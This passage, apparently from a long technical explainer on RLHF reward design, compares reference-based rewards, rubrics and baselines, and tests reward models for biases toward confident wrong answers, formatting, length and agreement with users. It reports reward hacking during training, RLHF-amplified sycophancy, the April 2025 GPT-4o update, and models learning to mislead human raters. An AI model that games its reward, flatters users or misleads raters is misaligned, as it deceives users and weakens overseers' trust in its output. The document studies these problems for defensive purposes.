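so the model learns that the second-best response should count as closer to the best one than the worst does. This stage used only 150,000 ranked examples and took half an hour. The first stage was the expensive one: for the version with 7 billion parameters, it occupied 912 GPUs for about a week.

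#### What similarity to a policy means

A policy is a probability distribution over responses, so two responses from the same policy may share few words. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "It came down in 1989" could easily come from the same policy, even though "The Berlin Wall fell in 1991" shares more words with the first. To tell policies apart, POLAR has to detect patterns that persist across responses, perhaps in length, tone, formatting and factual accuracy.

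The mathematical argument for doing this takes the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt

If the designer wants the policy to behave like a target policy π*, the ideal reward is high for responses that the target is much more likely to write than the starting policy is. Nobody can compute the ratio of these two probabilities when the target is a human expert or a closed commercial model, so POLAR estimates it from one sample of the target's writing, the reference.

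However, similarity to a source isn't the same as quality, and a bad reference would make POLAR reward the same flaws, so the second stage matters. In one test, the best of several ranked responses was the reference, and the model had to choose between the next two. The version of POLAR with 1.8 billion parameters agreed with people 66.3% of the time after the first stage and 74.0% after the second. The better of the two ordinary reward models, which had 27 billion parameters and was given no reference, reached 72.4%. POLAR's lead was small overall but large on science and technology questions (79.8% against 54.8%), where the reference is more likely to contain the answer.

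#### Training gains

Dou and colleagues then trained four policies on 1.25 million prompts, with references from strong models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older alternative to GRPO. These are average scores over 20 benchmarks:

| Policy | Before training | Imitating the references | Best ordinary reward model (72B) | POLAR (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
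| InternLM3-8B | 56.5 | 56.4 | 60.5 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.4 | – | 49.6 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 54.7 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.5 | 65.8 | 67.2 | 70.5 |

Imitation did badly here, unlike in the DPO experiments. The policies had already been trained for chat, and imitation tended to lower their scores in math, which AlpacaEval barely tests.

The POLAR team ran a comparison that separates the effect of the reference from that of the first training stage. On InternLM3-8B, an ordinary reward model trained on the same human rankings scored 59.7. Adding references without the first stage raised the score to 60.8, and the full method reached 63.2. For the smaller POLAR, the corresponding scores were 57.6, 59.5 and 62.6. The reference therefore accounts for one or two points of the lead and the first stage for two or three, although the first stage would make no sense without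 a reference to compare with.

#### Correct answers far from the reference

The paper reports POLAR's scores for the question of how many r's are in "strawberry". The reference gives the answer, 3, in one short sentence.

| Response | POLAR score |
|---|---|
| Exact copy of the reference | 0.69 |
| Same answer, slightly reworded | −1.34 |
| Spells out the word, then answers 3 | −6.48 |
| Short answer of 2, in the reference's wording | −9.52 |
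| Short answer of 2, reworded | −9.93 |

Every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, which would not happen with BLEU or ROUGE. But the response that spells out the word scores much closer to the wrong answers than to the copy. If GRPO used these scores for a group of the last four responses, the advantages would be 1.60 for the reworded answer, 0.10 for the careful one that spells out the word, and −0.79 and −0.91 for the wrong ones, so training would hardly reinforce the careful answer.

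The margins are even narrower on creative requests. When the request was for a witty one-sentence summary of the novel *Dune*, a good summary with a quite different joke from the reference's scored −6.9. A copy of the reference that replaced the spice and sandworms with magic and dark wizards scored −7.7, less than a point lower.

### Scoring against a baseline response

The next design doesn't reward similarity at all. The reward model scores the policy's response y and some other response y₀ to the same prompt, and the reward is

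reward = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y₀))

which under the Bradley-Terry model is the probability that a person would prefer y to y₀. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, call this Preference As Reward. Suppose the baseline response scores 1:

| Raw score of the response | Score minus baseline | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.88 |
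| 6 | 5 | 0.99 |

Raising the score from 0 to 3 adds 0.61 to the reward, but raising it from 3 to 6 adds only 0.11. The second increase moves towards the extreme scores, where a reward model is least reliable.

The paper calls the baseline y₀ the "reference response", but the starting policy writes it, so it is not a reference answer. The reward is the estimated chance that the policy's current response is better than what it would have written before training. This saves the cost of collecting reference answers, but the baseline gives the reward model no new information about what a good answer contains.

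The team averaged the rewards of ten baseline responses per prompt, then found that using a single baseline response worked about as well. Leaving out the baseline and using σ(r(x, y)) worked much worse. Raw rewards have no natural zero, so if typical responses to a prompt get a reward of 6, the sigmoid is almost flat there from the start of training and the policy has little to learn from.

#### Better stopping, not a better peak

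Fu and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma2-2B, with PPO, and had DeepSeek-V3 compare the trained policies' responses with the starting policy's. After one pass through the prompts, the policy trained on raw scores had a length-corrected win rate of 0.1%. Its responses had degenerated, and it answered a request for slides on chip design with a string of phrases about cosmic threads and celestial gardens. The policy trained with Preference As Reward had a win rate of 70.8%. A simpler method, which rescales each reward by the lowest and highest seen so far, reached 67.0% but broke down in a second pass, while Preference As Reward did not.

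With the best checkpoint (saved copy of the policy) from each run instead of the last, raw scores reach 70.5% and Preference As Reward 69.4%. So the method doesn't produce a better policy, as the paper acknowledges, but it gives a developer much more time to stop training. A developer who already tests checkpoints often, with a measure independent of the reward model, would gain little from the method.

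The paper also offers two theorems in favour of the sigmoid, but they support it only weakly. One bounds the variance of the total reward, but assumes that later rewards count for less than earlier ones, which wasn't true in the experiments. (Even without the theorem, a reward between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 1/4.) The other shows that the sigmoid gives less noisy updates than any random reward with the same average, such as a coin flip that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.88. It doesn't compare the sigmoid with other curves.

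GRPO weakens the effect because it divides by the standard deviation of the group. For example, if four responses have raw scores of 3, 4, 5 and 6 and the same baseline of 1, the sigmoid shrinks the gap between the best and the worst from 3 to 0.11. But after the division, their advantages differ by 2.57, compared with 2.68 for the raw scores. The responses keep their order and rough spacing, and most of the incentive to raise a score from 3 to 6 remains. In the team's GRPO runs, the sigmoid was only slightly better than raw scores late in training, and neither run showed reward hacking.

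#### A reference answer as the baseline

*Echo-N1* used the same formula with a highly rated response from its preference data as the fixed baseline. The policy began to exploit the reward model somewhat later than with raw scores, and did so by writing longer and longer responses. The experiment both added a reference and turned an unbounded score into a probability, so we can't tell whether the reference caused the delay. The results for Preference As Reward suggest that the probability alone might have been enough.

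The final system replaced the scalar reward model with an LLM judge that compared each response with a reference and returned 1 if the response was better and 0 if not. With this judge, the reward rose steadily, without the sudden spikes. The team deliberately used mediocre references for this run. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote responses of varying quality and graded them from 1 to 5, and the team used those graded 3.

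If the policy never beats the reference, or always does, the rewards in a group are all equal and GRPO provides no learning signal. This is a good reason to avoid excellent references with this kind of reward. The team also discarded prompts on which the policy already beat the reference reliably. Over a long run, the policy would reach that point on more and more prompts, so a developer would need to replace the references with better ones as it improves.

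### Turning the reference into a rubric

A rubric keeps the content of a reference and discards most of its wording. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model read each prompt with its reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, labelling each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A judge then checked the criteria one at a time, and the reward was the weighted share that the response met:

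reward = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls.

Suppose the rubric for the Berlin Wall question has an essential criterion (gives the year as 1989) with weight 1.0, an important one (contains no filler) with weight 0.7, and an optional one (doesn't hedge needlessly) with weight 0.3. The short answer A meets all three and scores 1. The hedged answer D scores 1.7/2.0 = 0.85, the padded answer B scores 1.3/2.0 = 0.65, and C, which gives the wrong year, scores 1.0/2.0 = 0.5. The answers are finally in the order that a sensible true reward would give, which is A, D, B, C. But C still earns half the marks for being brief and confident, and is only 0.15 behind B, which is correct. If the year had a weight of 5, C would drop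 to 0.17 and B would rise to 0.88.

Such weights are hard to choose, so the paper also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single grade from 1 to 10. This worked better than the weighted sum. It also makes for a clean comparison with direct grading, because the judge returns the same kind of grade and only the material in its prompt differs. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, trained on about 3,500 medical prompts and tested on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations:

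| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grade from 1 to 10, prompt and response only | 23.9% |
| Grade from 1 to 10, with the reference | 31.7% |
| Grade from 1 to 10, with a rubric written without the reference | 32.0% |
| Grade from 1 to 10, with a rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Grade from 1 to 10, with a rubric written from the reference | 35.9% |

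Showing the judge the reference added 7.8 points, and converting the reference into a rubric first added another 4.2. The paper says that even rubrics written without a reference significantly outperform grading directly against a reference, but the difference is 0.3 points, which is too small to be meaningful on 1,000 prompts. A rubric is clearly better than the reference answer only when it is written from a good answer.

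HealthBench may overstate this method's advantage, since it also scores responses with rubrics, written by physicians. A fairer test is GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. There the rubric-trained policy beat the one trained on plain grades by a relative margin of about 7%, but only slightly beat grading with the reference. Using the same generic criteria for every prompt did worse than using rubrics written for each prompt.

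Rubrics are also practical because a person can read and correct them before training starts. People still need to watch the policy, which may learn to satisfy the wording of a criterion without fulfilling its purpose.

### Weak and narrow references

A reference can be wrong, or right but too narrow. A wrong reference does the most damage when the judge treats it as correct. Shi and colleagues' prompt describes the reference as factually correct, so if it dates the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1991, a judge that follows the prompt will prefer response C. A rubric written from that reference would make the wrong year an essential criterion. The error matters less when the reference is used as a baseline, because the reward model scores it like any other response. If the model penalizes the mistake, the baseline is just easier to beat.

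Narrow references are probably the more common problem. Suppose the reference is "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and the policy writes "It fell on 9 November 1989, when East Germany opened its borders." Many users would prefer the second answer. But Shi and colleagues instruct the judge in both of their reference prompts to discourage content beyond the reference, and POLAR gives its highest scores to near copies. As the policy gets better than whoever wrote the references, these designs increasingly hold it back, much as ROUGE did with summarisers whose output people preferred to the original summaries.

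More references help a little. When Shi and colleagues had judges vote after seeing references from different models, accuracy was 81.4% with one reference, 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five. It may help more to change the instructions so that the judge uses the reference to check facts and requirements but can still reward useful additions, though they did not test this.

Which design to use depends mostly on how much good responses to the same prompt differ:

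- For questions with a definite answer in free-form text, put the reference in the judge's prompt and tell the judge what to check. This is the cheapest option and helps small judges most.
- For long expert answers, as in medicine, where a response can be right in some respects and dangerously wrong in others, write a rubric from the reference and have an expert correct a sample.
- For a broad mixture of chat, coding and knowledge tasks, with strong references for every prompt, POLAR had the best training results of the reward models it was compared with. It suits a developer who is content for the policy to resemble the model that wrote the references.
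- For poems, jokes and personal conversation, use a baseline, since a response can then win by being better in its own way. If there are no references, the starting policy can supply one.

A baseline relies entirely on the reward model or judge to assess quality, so any bias it has toward long answers affects the scores. *Echo-N1*'s reward model chose correctly in 98% of held-out pairs, but its policy still learned to write until it reached the length limit.

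## Testing what a score rewards before training

A reward model as accurate as *Echo-N1*'s can still reward length. The two responses in an ordinary preference pair differ in many ways, so accuracy on such pairs doesn't show which differences affect the score. Scoring controlled pairs, whose two responses differ in only one feature, shows whether the score depends on that feature. This test takes a few hundred pairs and no training, and it works for reward models, LLM judges and overlap metrics.

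### Building controlled pairs

1. Choose a feature that shouldn't decide the ranking, such as hedging, bold type or agreement with the user.
2. Collect responses to about 200 prompts of the kind that training will use, preferably written by the policy itself. Make a second version of each response that differs only in that feature.
3. Score both versions and record how often the version with the feature wins, counting a tie as half a win. If the feature adds nothing, it should win about 50% of the time.
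4. Give the feature to the wrong side. Pair a correct response that lacks the favoured feature with an incorrect one that has it, and record how often the incorrect one now wins.

The last step matters most, because a slight preference for bold type does little harm if correct responses still score higher. With 200 pairs, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a result of 55% could easily be due to chance.

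In the Berlin Wall example, the obvious comparison is between the hedged correct response D ("I believe it fell in 1989, though I could be mistaken") and the confident wrong response C ("The Berlin Wall fell in 1991"). But these differ in both the year and the hedge, so if C wins, we can't tell why. Four versions of one sentence separate the two. Suppose a reward model adds 1.0 for the right year and takes off 1.5 for a hedge:

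| | 1989 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Hedged | 0.5 | −0.5 |

This model scores the correct year higher whenever both answers are plain or both are hedged, so it would look perfect on most test sets. But it scores the plain wrong answer above the hedged correct one. If GRPO treated these four answers as a group, the plain wrong answer would get an advantage of 0.28 and the hedged correct one −0.28.

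### Confident wrong answers and hedged correct ones

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Three came from Skywork's current series, one came from Ai2, and the fifth was an older model built on a small network called DeBERTa. The questions had known answers, and the hedge was always "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A sensible score would be highest for the plain correct answer, followed by the hedged correct one, the hedged wrong one and the plain wrong one.

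The table shows how often the hedged correct answer scored higher than the plain wrong one, in percent. The last column is the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, from hedging the correct answer:

| Reward model | Grade-school maths | MMLU (academic subjects) | PlausibleQA (facts) | BigBench (mixed tasks) | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 26.5 | 46.3 | 66.8 | 43.0 | 27.1 |
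| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 47.1 | 55.6 | 62.8 | 46.7 | 23.1 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 25.4 | 30.9 | 24.4 | 31.7 | 30.6 |
| Ai2, Llama 8B | 35.1 | 56.8 | 77.7 | 38.6 | 22.6 |
| DeBERTa | 32.0 | 46.0 | 40.1 | 42.3 | 9.4 |

Hedging lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points across the five models. The Llama-based Skywork model, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, ranked the confident wrong answer first on almost three-quarters of the maths questions. DeBERTa lost the least accuracy only because it was close to chance even without hedges.

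When both answers were wrong, the models usually scored the confident one higher too. On maths, the Llama-based Skywork model scored the hedged wrong answer higher in only 0.7% of cases. The only exception among the 20 combinations of model and dataset was Ai2's model on PlausibleQA, which scored the hedged answer higher 62.6% of the time.

On MMLU, the Llama-based Skywork reward model scored the plain correct answer above the hedged one 99.7% of the time on questions it ranked correctly and 98.6% of the time on those it got wrong. Penalising hedging would be reasonable if the model did so only on questions where it could recognise the right answer. Training on this score would teach a policy to sound certain whether or not it is right.

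The test used only one stock phrase, and many users dislike a needless "I'm not entirely sure". Their dislike might justify ranking the plain correct answer first, but not ranking a wrong answer above a correct one.

### Lists, bold type and emoji

Formatting is easy to test because a program can often remove it without touching the words. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took responses that contained a given kind of formatting, removed it, and had several models compare the two versions. They used 200 pairs for each kind. These are the percentages of pairs in which the formatted version won:

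| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 87.3 |
| Skywork-Critic (written judgements) | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 75.0 |
| ArmoRM (scalar) | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 27.0 |
| FsfairX (scalar) | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 64.5 |
| OffsetBias (FsfairX after debiasing) | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 62.0 |

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to current ones. All five favoured bold type, but they disagreed about emoji, so a developer can't assume that one model's biases carry over to another. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further on data meant to remove several other biases. It had a weaker preference for bold type than FsfairX but a stronger preference for lists. Training against some biases can therefore strengthen another, a problem that also affects length corrections.

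People also like formatting, though the evidence is less direct. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, 38.8% of the preferred responses contained lists, compared with 31.7% of the rejected ones. Bold type appeared in 7.6% of the preferred responses and 4.5% of the rejected ones. These aren't controlled pairs, and better responses may contain more lists.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much biased data it takes to create such a preference. They started with 71,600 preference pairs, deleted every example that contained the format in question, and added a small number of pairs that were identical except that the preferred response had the format. Then they trained a reward model on the mixture:

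| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Roughly 100 pairs raised the win rate for lists by 20 points, and roughly 500 raised the win rate for bold type by 30. The Bradley-Terry loss explains why so few suffice. When two responses are identical except for a list, the model can lower its loss on that pair only by giving lists a higher score. The team had deleted all other examples of the format, so nothing in the remaining data counteracted this effect. An ordinary dataset, with lists among both its preferred and its rejected responses, would probably be harder to bias, but a small batch from labellers who like bold headings could still have a disproportionate effect.

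The bias then carried over to policies. Llama-3-8B already used a lot of bold type and lists, and DPO training with the biased reward models made it use more.

### Position and familiar writing styles

If a question lists several options, a reward model's score may depend on where the correct one appears. Reward models score one response at a time, so they avoid the bias towards the first response that can affect a judge comparing two. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option through positions A to D and measured accuracy at each. On grade-school maths, the standard deviation across positions was 27.7 points for DeBERTa and 7.6 for the Llama-based Skywork model. On MMLU, it was only 0.8 points for the Skywork model. The bias also appeared when the options were written out in a sentence. DeBERTa was more accurate when the correct option came last, while the newer models were usually more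 accurate when it came first.

Writing style is harder to isolate, since nobody can change a whole style and be sure of leaving the content alone. Fein and colleagues therefore used a correlation. For each of 4,800 responses, they computed how probable the text was under a particular language model m:

s = log P(response | prompt, m) / number of bytes

They subtracted the median of the same quantity across nine other language models, so a high result means that the text is more typical of m than of the others. They then correlated this result with the reward.

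The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Even the largest accounts for only 14% of the variation in reward ranks (0.37 squared).

Fein and colleagues interpret this as familiar styles contaminating the reward, perhaps the styles of the models that wrote the preference data. I find that plausible but unproven, because responses typical of a fairly capable model may also be better, and the correlation doesn't control for quality. The reward models also don't consistently favour the styles of related models. The Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B had a correlation of only 0.06 with Qwen3-8B's style. A developer could test the effect more directly by having several language models paraphrase the same correct answer and comparing the scores.

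### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is wrong. A developer can test for it by keeping the responses the same and adding a hint to the prompt, such as "I think it was 1991" for the question about the Berlin Wall. Fein and colleagues did this on questions that each reward model had ranked correctly without the hint, so a lack of knowledge wouldn't explain a switch. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the best model (Skywork's Qwen 8B) switched to it in 24% of cases, the Llama-based Skywork model in 31%, Ai2's model in 58% and DeBERTa in 63%.

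The test also needs cases where the user is right, because a score that penalized all agreement would otherwise pass. When the user suggested the correct answer and the model had already ranked it first without the suggestion, Ai2's model kept it first 99.6% of the time and the Llama-based Skywork model kept it first 89% of the time.

#### From human choices to trained behaviour

A reward model may learn to favor agreement with the user from the human comparisons it is trained on. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) labelled features of the responses in Anthropic's helpfulness data and fitted a logistic regression to predict which response people had preferred. The regression was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as accurate as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although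 truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

Later measurements suggest a weaker effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred when agreement was appropriate. Human preference data therefore doesn't always teach models to flatter, though it may for some topics and labelling methods.

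Even a small bias can grow in training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens, using the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β. Suppose the user has a false belief and the starting policy agrees with probability p. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over its agreeing responses, and m₀ the same average over its corrections. The best policy then agrees with probability

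p · m₁ / (p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀)

which is higher than p exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. If the starting policy agrees 20% of the time and every agreeing response scores 0.5 points above every correction, the best policy agrees 29% of the time with β = 1 and 97% of the time with β = 0.1. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, but it moves in the same direction.

A developer should compare the top-scoring responses of each kind as well as the averages, because the exponential gives the highest scores extra weight. Suppose half of the agreeing responses score 0 and half score 2, while every correction scores 1.2. Corrections have the higher average, but with β = 1, m₁ is 4.19 and m₀ is only 3.32, so agreement still increases. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they considered.

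Human labels can also get worse as the policy changes. Fein and colleagues cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025), in which Wen, Zhong and colleagues argue that RLHF can make a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right. If so, the same raters would reward these persuasive errors in new comparisons. The correct answers in a controlled-pair test should therefore come from an answer key or from experts with time to check.

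#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early explanation. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but it can favour agreeable responses. Together with other changes, the new signal weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

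Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 1 point above an agreeing reply, and the ratings signal scores it 2 points below. If the ratings signal is added to the main signal with a weight of 0.4, the correction still leads by 0.2 points, but at a weight of 0.6 it trails by 0.2. A controlled-pair test should therefore use the combined reward, with the same weights as training.

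OpenAI's checks before release didn't include a test for sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. But the trial was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new reward had trained the model to win. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. The company then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat sycophancy as a reason to block a launch.

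This is the company's own account, written within days. The company doesn't report a training run without the ratings signal, and it says that user memory, another ChatGPT feature, made the effect worse in some cases. So we don't know how much of the change the ratings caused.

### Which biases one direction can remove

Once a test has found a bias, a developer would like to remove it without training a new reward model. Fein and colleagues tried a simple method that edits h, the list of numbers that the output layer turns into a score. They averaged h over responses with the unwanted feature and over matching responses without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p. They then replaced h with

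h − α(p · h)p

which, at α = 1, removes everything that lies along p.

Suppose h has only two numbers, and the output layer's weights are 0.75 and 1. A plain answer gives (2, 1) and scores 2.5, while a hedged one gives (0, 1) and scores 1.0. The two answers differ only in the first number, so the method sets that number to zero, and both then score 1.0. But if the first number also helps to indicate whether the answer is correct, the score loses that information too.

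The method worked well for hedging. Hedging a correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average before the correction and by about zero after it. The corrected reward models also tended to score the plain answer higher on questions they ranked correctly and the hedged answer higher on questions they got wrong. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. Results for position were mixed, as DeBERTa's spread across positions on maths fell from 27.7 points to 4.3 but the Llama-based Skywork model's didn't improve.

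The correction had a different effect on agreement with suggestions. On MMLU, it lowered the rate at which Ai2's model followed a wrong suggestion from 50% to 36%. But on questions the model had answered incorrectly without a suggestion, it also lowered the rate at which a correct suggestion helped, from 83% to 37%. On maths, the model followed wrong suggestions more often after the correction.

A second test asks whether one direction holds all the information about a feature that a linear classifier can use. Fein and colleagues trained such a classifier to detect the feature from h, removed the direction it used, and trained another. They measured each classifier by the probability that it ranks a random example with the feature above one without it, so 0.5 is chance:

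| Feature | First classifier, range over five models | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Agreeing with a wrong user or a right one | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |
| Writing style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |

Hedging is consistent with a single direction. Even the first classifier poorly separated deference to a user who was wrong from agreement with one who was right, which helps explain why removing one also removed the other. The table doesn't clearly support Fein and colleagues' decision to group style with agreement as difficult, since the figures for style look similar to those for position.

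They didn't train a policy on scores corrected for hedging, so it isn't known whether the correction would still work during training. They also warn that removing one bias may push the policy towards another.

### What benchmark accuracy predicts

Public benchmarks are a quicker way to compare reward models, and some include controlled comparisons. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the sentence false, but one reward model scored the two versions 4.48 and 4.47.

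RM-Bench pairs correct and incorrect responses in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. In the hard comparisons, the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. The best model of 2024, an earlier Skywork model, scored the correct response higher in 74.7% of comparisons with matching styles but only 46.6% of the hard ones. Skywork's current Llama-based model averages 92.8% on the whole benchmark. But RM-Bench doesn't vary hedging, so it can't reveal that this same model often scored confident wrong answers above hedged correct ones.

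*RewardBench 2* is broader, with 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". In the first five, the reward model must pick the one right response out of four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. In the last, every correct answer should score above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the correct ones.

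These benchmark scores predict best-of-n results well. Across 113 reward models, benchmark accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses that each model picked from 16 candidates. The scores were much less predictive for reinforcement learning. When the team trained policies with 17 of the reward models, low scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from about 50 to 68 produced about equally good policies. The exceptions were reward models that came from a different lineage than the policy or had been trained on different prompts. Even when these scored high, they often failed to help.

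Other experiments had similar results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse training results. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also reports that a reward model with a better RewardBench score didn't necessarily produce a better policy, and that its vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and policy performance, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench, but they tested only four reward models and neither correlation was statistically significant.

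The results for best-of-n and training plausibly differ because best-of-n depends only on how the reward model ranks responses, while training also depends on the gaps between scores. Training also keeps changing the policy, so the reward model soon has to score responses unlike any in the benchmark.

Some ranking errors also matter much less than others. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out that training rarely makes a response more likely if it scores below the policy's average. Suppose the policy's responses to a prompt average 1.0, and the reward model gives a good response 0.2 and a bad one 0.4. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a mistake, but training would discourage both. The paper's adjusted accuracy therefore does not count an error if every bad response scores below the policy's average.

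An error in the reward can even help training. If a mediocre response is much more common than the best one, rewarding it accurately can make the policy settle on it for a long time, while scoring it too low would prevent this. Shang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once. When each constraint earned half credit, the policy sometimes learned only the easier one, whereas rewarding only full success taught it both. In other cases, partial credit worked better.

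They tested the adjusted accuracy with 13 reward models and four policies. It usually predicted training gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but no version had a correlation above 0.4, and some correlations were negative. They measured true quality with a reward model, ArmoRM, which chose the bold version in 98% of Zhang and colleagues' pairs. They got similar results with a different reward model and with a GPT judge, so ArmoRM's biases probably don't explain the weak correlations.

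LLM judges can also give the right verdict for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got much worse even as its reward rose. The team used Gemini 3 Pro to check the judges' explanations for their correct verdicts. On RewardBench 2, it rejected 36.7% of RRM-32B's explanations and 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's. In a typical failure, a judge correctly chose the kinder reply to someone upset about a failed presentation, but gave the reply's bulleted list as the reason.

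That is only one pair of judges, and a written explanation may not show what determined the verdict. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the model explanations it used for checking, and it gave itself the highest marks of any judge. Still, reading a sample of explanations takes little time and may reveal a feature worth testing with controlled pairs.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) recommends that benchmarks keep good and bad responses as similar as possible apart from correctness, compare many responses to each prompt, and draw them from a variety of models. A developer can do the same in a private test and include responses from the policy to be trained. I would use public benchmarks to rule out weak reward models, test the remaining few on controlled pairs, and then do a short training run with each, judging the results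 by something other than the reward model.

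## Measuring and correcting length bias

If a score rises with length more than quality justifies, training tends to lengthen responses before it improves them, because a policy can nearly always write a longer answer even when it can't find a better one. Length is also easy to count, so researchers have studied this bias more than any other and proposed many corrections, several of which cause new problems.

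### How length gets into the score

Some of the dependence comes from the people who label preference pairs. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng et al., 2025) points out that labellers are usually told to choose the response that gives more information, which takes more words. Labellers may also favour a longer response that adds nothing. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) cites evidence that both people and language models often prefer the longer of two responses with the same content.

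The preference labels slightly favor longer responses. Singhal and colleagues found that the longer response was preferred 55.7% of the time in WebGPT (long answers to questions, compared by people), 59.6% in Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and 63.1% in RLCD (synthetic conversations).

Reward models trained on these datasets depended on length far more than such mild imbalances would suggest. Singhal and colleagues found that the gap between the two responses' scores stayed small for most training pairs. It grew large mostly on pairs where the longer response was the preferred one. When a model scored the rejected response much higher, that response was usually the longer one. Length seems to have been the easiest feature for the models to learn.

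Length bias may arise even when the preferred responses in the training data aren't longer on average. Li, Cheng and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs in which the preferred text averaged 623 tokens and the rejected text 707, counting the prompt. Its scores still had a correlation of 0.53 with length on RM-Bench. However, the longer response could have been preferred in most pairs, since a few very long rejected responses could produce that difference in averages.

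Length can also affect how well an answer serves the user. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) reports that users tend to want detail when a request begins "Explain to me like I'm five", but a direct answer when they ask what gives garlic its spice. In forum data, the correlation between length and human ratings varied by topic. A correction that makes the score independent of length would therefore remove real preferences about length.

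### Measuring the dependence

The most common measure of length bias is the Pearson correlation between length and score. The four Berlin Wall responses have 4, 33, 6 and 11 words, and the invented reward model gave them 1.0, 2.0, 0.5 and 0.5, so the correlation is 0.87. Scores from different prompts aren't comparable, so it is best to compute the correlation within each prompt and then average over prompts. Singhal and colleagues did this with eight responses per prompt and got 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

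A correlation doesn't show whether the longer responses deserved their higher scores. Two other tests come closer to answering that:

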